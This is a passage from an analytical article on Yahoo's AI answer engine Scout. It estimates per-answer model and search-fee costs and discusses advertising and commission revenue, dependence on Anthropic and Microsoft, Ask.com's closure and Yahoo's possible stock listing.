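StatCounter calculates these shares from visits that search engines send to websites carrying its tracking code. People who read a Scout answer without clicking a link aren't counted, so Yahoo's measured share could fall even as Scout became more popular. The ranking also leaves out chatbots. If it included ChatGPT, ChatGPT would probably take third place from Yahoo.

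Lanzone has made a similar-sounding claim, reported by Axios in June, that Yahoo is the third-largest US web property. That ranking covers the audience for all of Yahoo, including email and fantasy sports, so it is a poor measure of search use.

He told The Verge that nobody chooses Yahoo over Google for searching, but that hundreds of millions of people visit Yahoo for other reasons, see a search box and occasionally use it. He plans to get them to search more often, as he did when he worked on the search engine Ask Jeeves, later Ask.com, in the early 2000s. In his example, an Ask visitor who made 1.5 searches a month might make three after the results improved, which would double searches and advertising revenue without new visitors.

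The same approach could work at Yahoo because its audience is so large. One extra search a month from each of its 250 million US users would add 3 billion searches a year. Near Media also thought in January that Scout was unlikely to take market share from Gemini or ChatGPT, but that Yahoo would consider it a success if existing users searched more often.

### What an answer costs

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge one price for the input, which includes the instructions, the question and the retrieved sources, and a higher price for the output, which is the answer. A service that buys web material also pays a search fee:

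cost of an answer = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + (searches × search fee)

Anthropic's public price for Haiku 4.5, the model Scout most likely launched with, is $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If Scout sends the model 5,000 tokens and gets back a 500-token answer (about 375 words), the input would cost half a cent and the output a quarter of a cent, or $7.50 per 1,000 answers.

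The only convenient public price for the search fee is the $14 per 1,000 transactions that Microsoft charges for its standard Bing grounding product. Yahoo almost certainly has a different deal, but this price gives a rough idea of the cost. The table also includes a short answer that needs no web search and a long one that needs three.

| Assumed answer | Input tokens | Output tokens | Model cost per 1,000 | Bing cost per 1,000 | Total for 3 billion |
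|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no web search | 2,000 | 200 | $3.00 | $0 | $9 million |
| Medium, one search | 5,000 | 500 | $7.50 | $14 | $64.5 million |
| Long, three searches | 15,000 | 1,000 | $20.00 | $42 | $186 million |

In the medium case, Bing's search fee is nearly twice the cost of the model, Haiku. Halving the search fee would cut the total cost by 33%, compared with 17% for halving the price of Haiku. Yahoo can avoid part of the search fee when its own data is enough to answer a question, as it may be for a share price or a football score.

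The choice of model still affects the cost. Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's mid-sized model from the same period, launched at three times Haiku's price per token. Using it for the medium answer would add $15 per 1,000 answers, or $45 million over 3 billion.

Yahoo's actual bill could be well below these estimates. Large customers often negotiate discounts, and Yahoo can store the answer to a popular question, such as the final score of the Super Bowl, and show it to many people without running the model again. Personalisation reduces this saving, because an answer based on one user's memories is of little use to anyone else.

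The estimates also leave out staff, Yahoo's own computers and payments to publishers. Yahoo's contract prices with Anthropic and Microsoft are not public. When Axios asked Lanzone about AI usage costs in June, he avoided the question and mentioned the benefit of being a private company. In March he had called the combination of Yahoo's data and Haiku "much more affordable". That is believable compared with the price of training a model, but it doesn't show whether Scout covers its costs.

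### Advertising, commissions and Yahoo's other products

Scout is free, and Eric Feng told Axios at launch that Yahoo wanted it to be "always free". It therefore has to earn money from advertisers and shops, or by bringing people to other parts of Yahoo.

Yahoo began showing ads on a small percentage of queries in January. According to Search Engine Land, they appear at the bottom of some answers. Microsoft's advertising business supplies them, Yahoo decides how they look, and the advertiser pays only when someone clicks. Yahoo expected fewer ads than on its ordinary search pages. The reviewer at Near Media saw only one ad in numerous searches, from the travel company Expedia, but predicted that many more would follow. Yahoo does not appear to have said how many Scout answers carry ads now.

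Suppose an advertiser pays $1 for a click and Yahoo keeps 80 cents after Microsoft's share. Scout would then need about 27 clicks to cover the estimated $21.50 cost of 1,000 medium answers. If ads appeared below only one answer in ten, more than a quarter of the people who saw one would have to click it, which is very unlikely. If ads appeared below half of the answers, a little over 5% would have to click.

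This gives Yahoo a reason to show more ads, or to focus on subjects where advertisers pay more per click. An insurer may pay $10 for a visit from someone comparing car policies, and at that price three clicks would be enough. Someone who asks when the Winter Olympics started is worth almost nothing to an advertiser, but the answer costs about as much to produce.

Lanzone wants to keep something close to ordinary search advertising, in which companies bid on keywords and users click links clearly labelled as paid. He told The Verge that this would be far more efficient than having an AI agent carry out a long series of steps and then charging for the result. He also said that people accept ads on commercial queries. This is true of a list of links, where an ad is one option among many. Readers may find it harder to tell whether an advertiser influenced a recommendation when the ad appears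 below a written answer that seems to be based on a comparison of the options.

Yahoo earns a commission when a user buys something through its shopping links, which also launched in January. If a shop pays 5% on an $80 jacket, Yahoo gets $4, so five or six sales would cover the cost of 1,000 medium answers. These links suit a search for a particular jacket much better than a question about a storm. Search Engine Land saw product results labeled with a notice that Yahoo may earn commission from the links.

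Scout can also reduce Yahoo's existing income. When a user reads a Scout answer instead of a results page with several ads, Yahoo may lose more income from ad clicks than it gains from the answer. Lanzone replies that people were already starting to take such searches to chatbots, so Yahoo had to offer AI answers to keep them. If he is right, Yahoo would otherwise lose the search entirely, so even modest income from a Scout answer with one ad would be worth having.

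Scout may also help Yahoo's other businesses earn money. For example, a user who asks why Lucid Group's shares fell and then opens the chart in Yahoo Finance will see ads there. Yahoo also runs a demand-side platform, a service through which advertisers buy space across many websites and streaming services, including Netflix and Spotify. Lanzone says that less than 10% of the ads bought through the platform appear on Yahoo, and that the platform's advantage is what Yahoo knows about its logged-in users. Questions people ask Scout could add to that knowledge, although Yahoo hasn't said how much those questions are worth.

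Yahoo may sell that platform, however. Digiday reported that efforts to sell it had been under way since late 2024, though in March Lanzone called it the "crown jewel" of the advertising business Yahoo inherited. Both could be true, since a valuable business is easier to sell. A sale would make it harder for Yahoo to profit from Scout's data outside its own sites.

### Relying on Anthropic and Microsoft

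Microsoft supplies both Scout's ads and its web material, so it can affect what Scout earns and what it costs. When Microsoft closed its older search service, developers faced price increases of 40% or more. A 40% increase in the public Bing fee would add $5.60 to the cost of 1,000 medium answers, or nearly $17 million over 3 billion answers.

Training its own model would be expensive for Yahoo. OpenAI's chief executive has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. By comparison, 3 billion medium answers from Haiku cost $22.5 million at its public price. Yahoo would also have to keep training new versions of its own model and pay for the computers that run them. It could avoid most of the training cost by using a model that anyone can download, but it would still have to run the model and build its own safeguards.

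Owning an index would be a bigger commitment, because Yahoo would have to keep crawling the web for as long as it ran the search engine. With about 3% of the market, it would have to spread that cost over far fewer searches than Google or Microsoft can. Renting an index makes sense at this size, and probably still would if Scout's use doubled.

The Verge's interviewer suggested that the Anthropic deal resembled Yahoo's decision in 2000 to hand search to Google, which Lanzone calls the company's "original sin". Lanzone compared that older deal to Google putting ChatGPT's logo on every results page today and paying to do so. The Anthropic deal differs because Scout's users see a Yahoo product and have little reason to think about Claude, whereas under the Google deal, Yahoo's users could see Google's name and go there directly the next time.

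But Anthropic also offers Claude directly to the public, so it competes with Yahoo as well as supplying it. Lanzone acknowledges the risk that AI companies will take over what their customers do, and says Yahoo "might be collateral damage", but he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have more important targets. That is somewhat reassuring while Yahoo is small, but less so if Scout succeeds. Yahoo is better protected by its ability to switch to another model without moving its users' email accounts, watchlists and fantasy teams.

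### Ask.com closes, and Yahoo may go public

While Scout was in beta, the American internet company IAC closed another old search brand, Ask.com. It shut the site on 1 May 2026, together with the rest of its search business. IAC's *A Farewell to Ask.com* (2026) attributes the closure to the company's effort to "sharpen its focus" and doesn't mention AI or give any usage figures.

Lanzone ran Ask.com before IAC closed it. Like Yahoo, Ask.com had a familiar name but was far behind Google. Yahoo has the advantage of services Ask.com lacked, such as Yahoo Mail and Yahoo Finance, which bring people back every day even if they don't come for search. The closure also shows that an owner can drop a search engine even after 30 years if it expects to make more money elsewhere.

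Apollo holds 90% of Yahoo and Verizon kept the other 10%, according to MediaPost (2026). Private equity firms such as Apollo generally buy companies to sell them later or list them on a stock market. Lanzone discussed both possibilities in February in The Information's *OpenAI Snaps Up OpenClaw, Yahoo’s AI Search Engine ‘Scout’* (2026). MediaPost reported that Yahoo had not filed to go public by then.

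In March, Lanzone told the Associated Press that a successful Scout could lead to a return to the stock market. By June he was more direct, telling Axios that "the plan is not to stay private forever" and that a listing was probably not "too far off", though Yahoo had some internal work to finish first. He gave no date, and he has reason to be careful, because he told The Verge that a badly chosen phrase in an earlier interview had led to reports that Yahoo was about to go public.

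Lanzone describes Yahoo as "very profitable", with revenue in the billions, but Liedtke reports that he declined to be more specific. If Yahoo listed its shares in the United States, it would have to publish audited accounts and describe its main business risks, which would probably include its reliance on Microsoft and Anthropic. The accounts might still combine Scout's results with those of the rest of Yahoo Search. Until it lists, Yahoo can choose which figures to release, and a company preparing for investors has an obvious reason to choose large ones.
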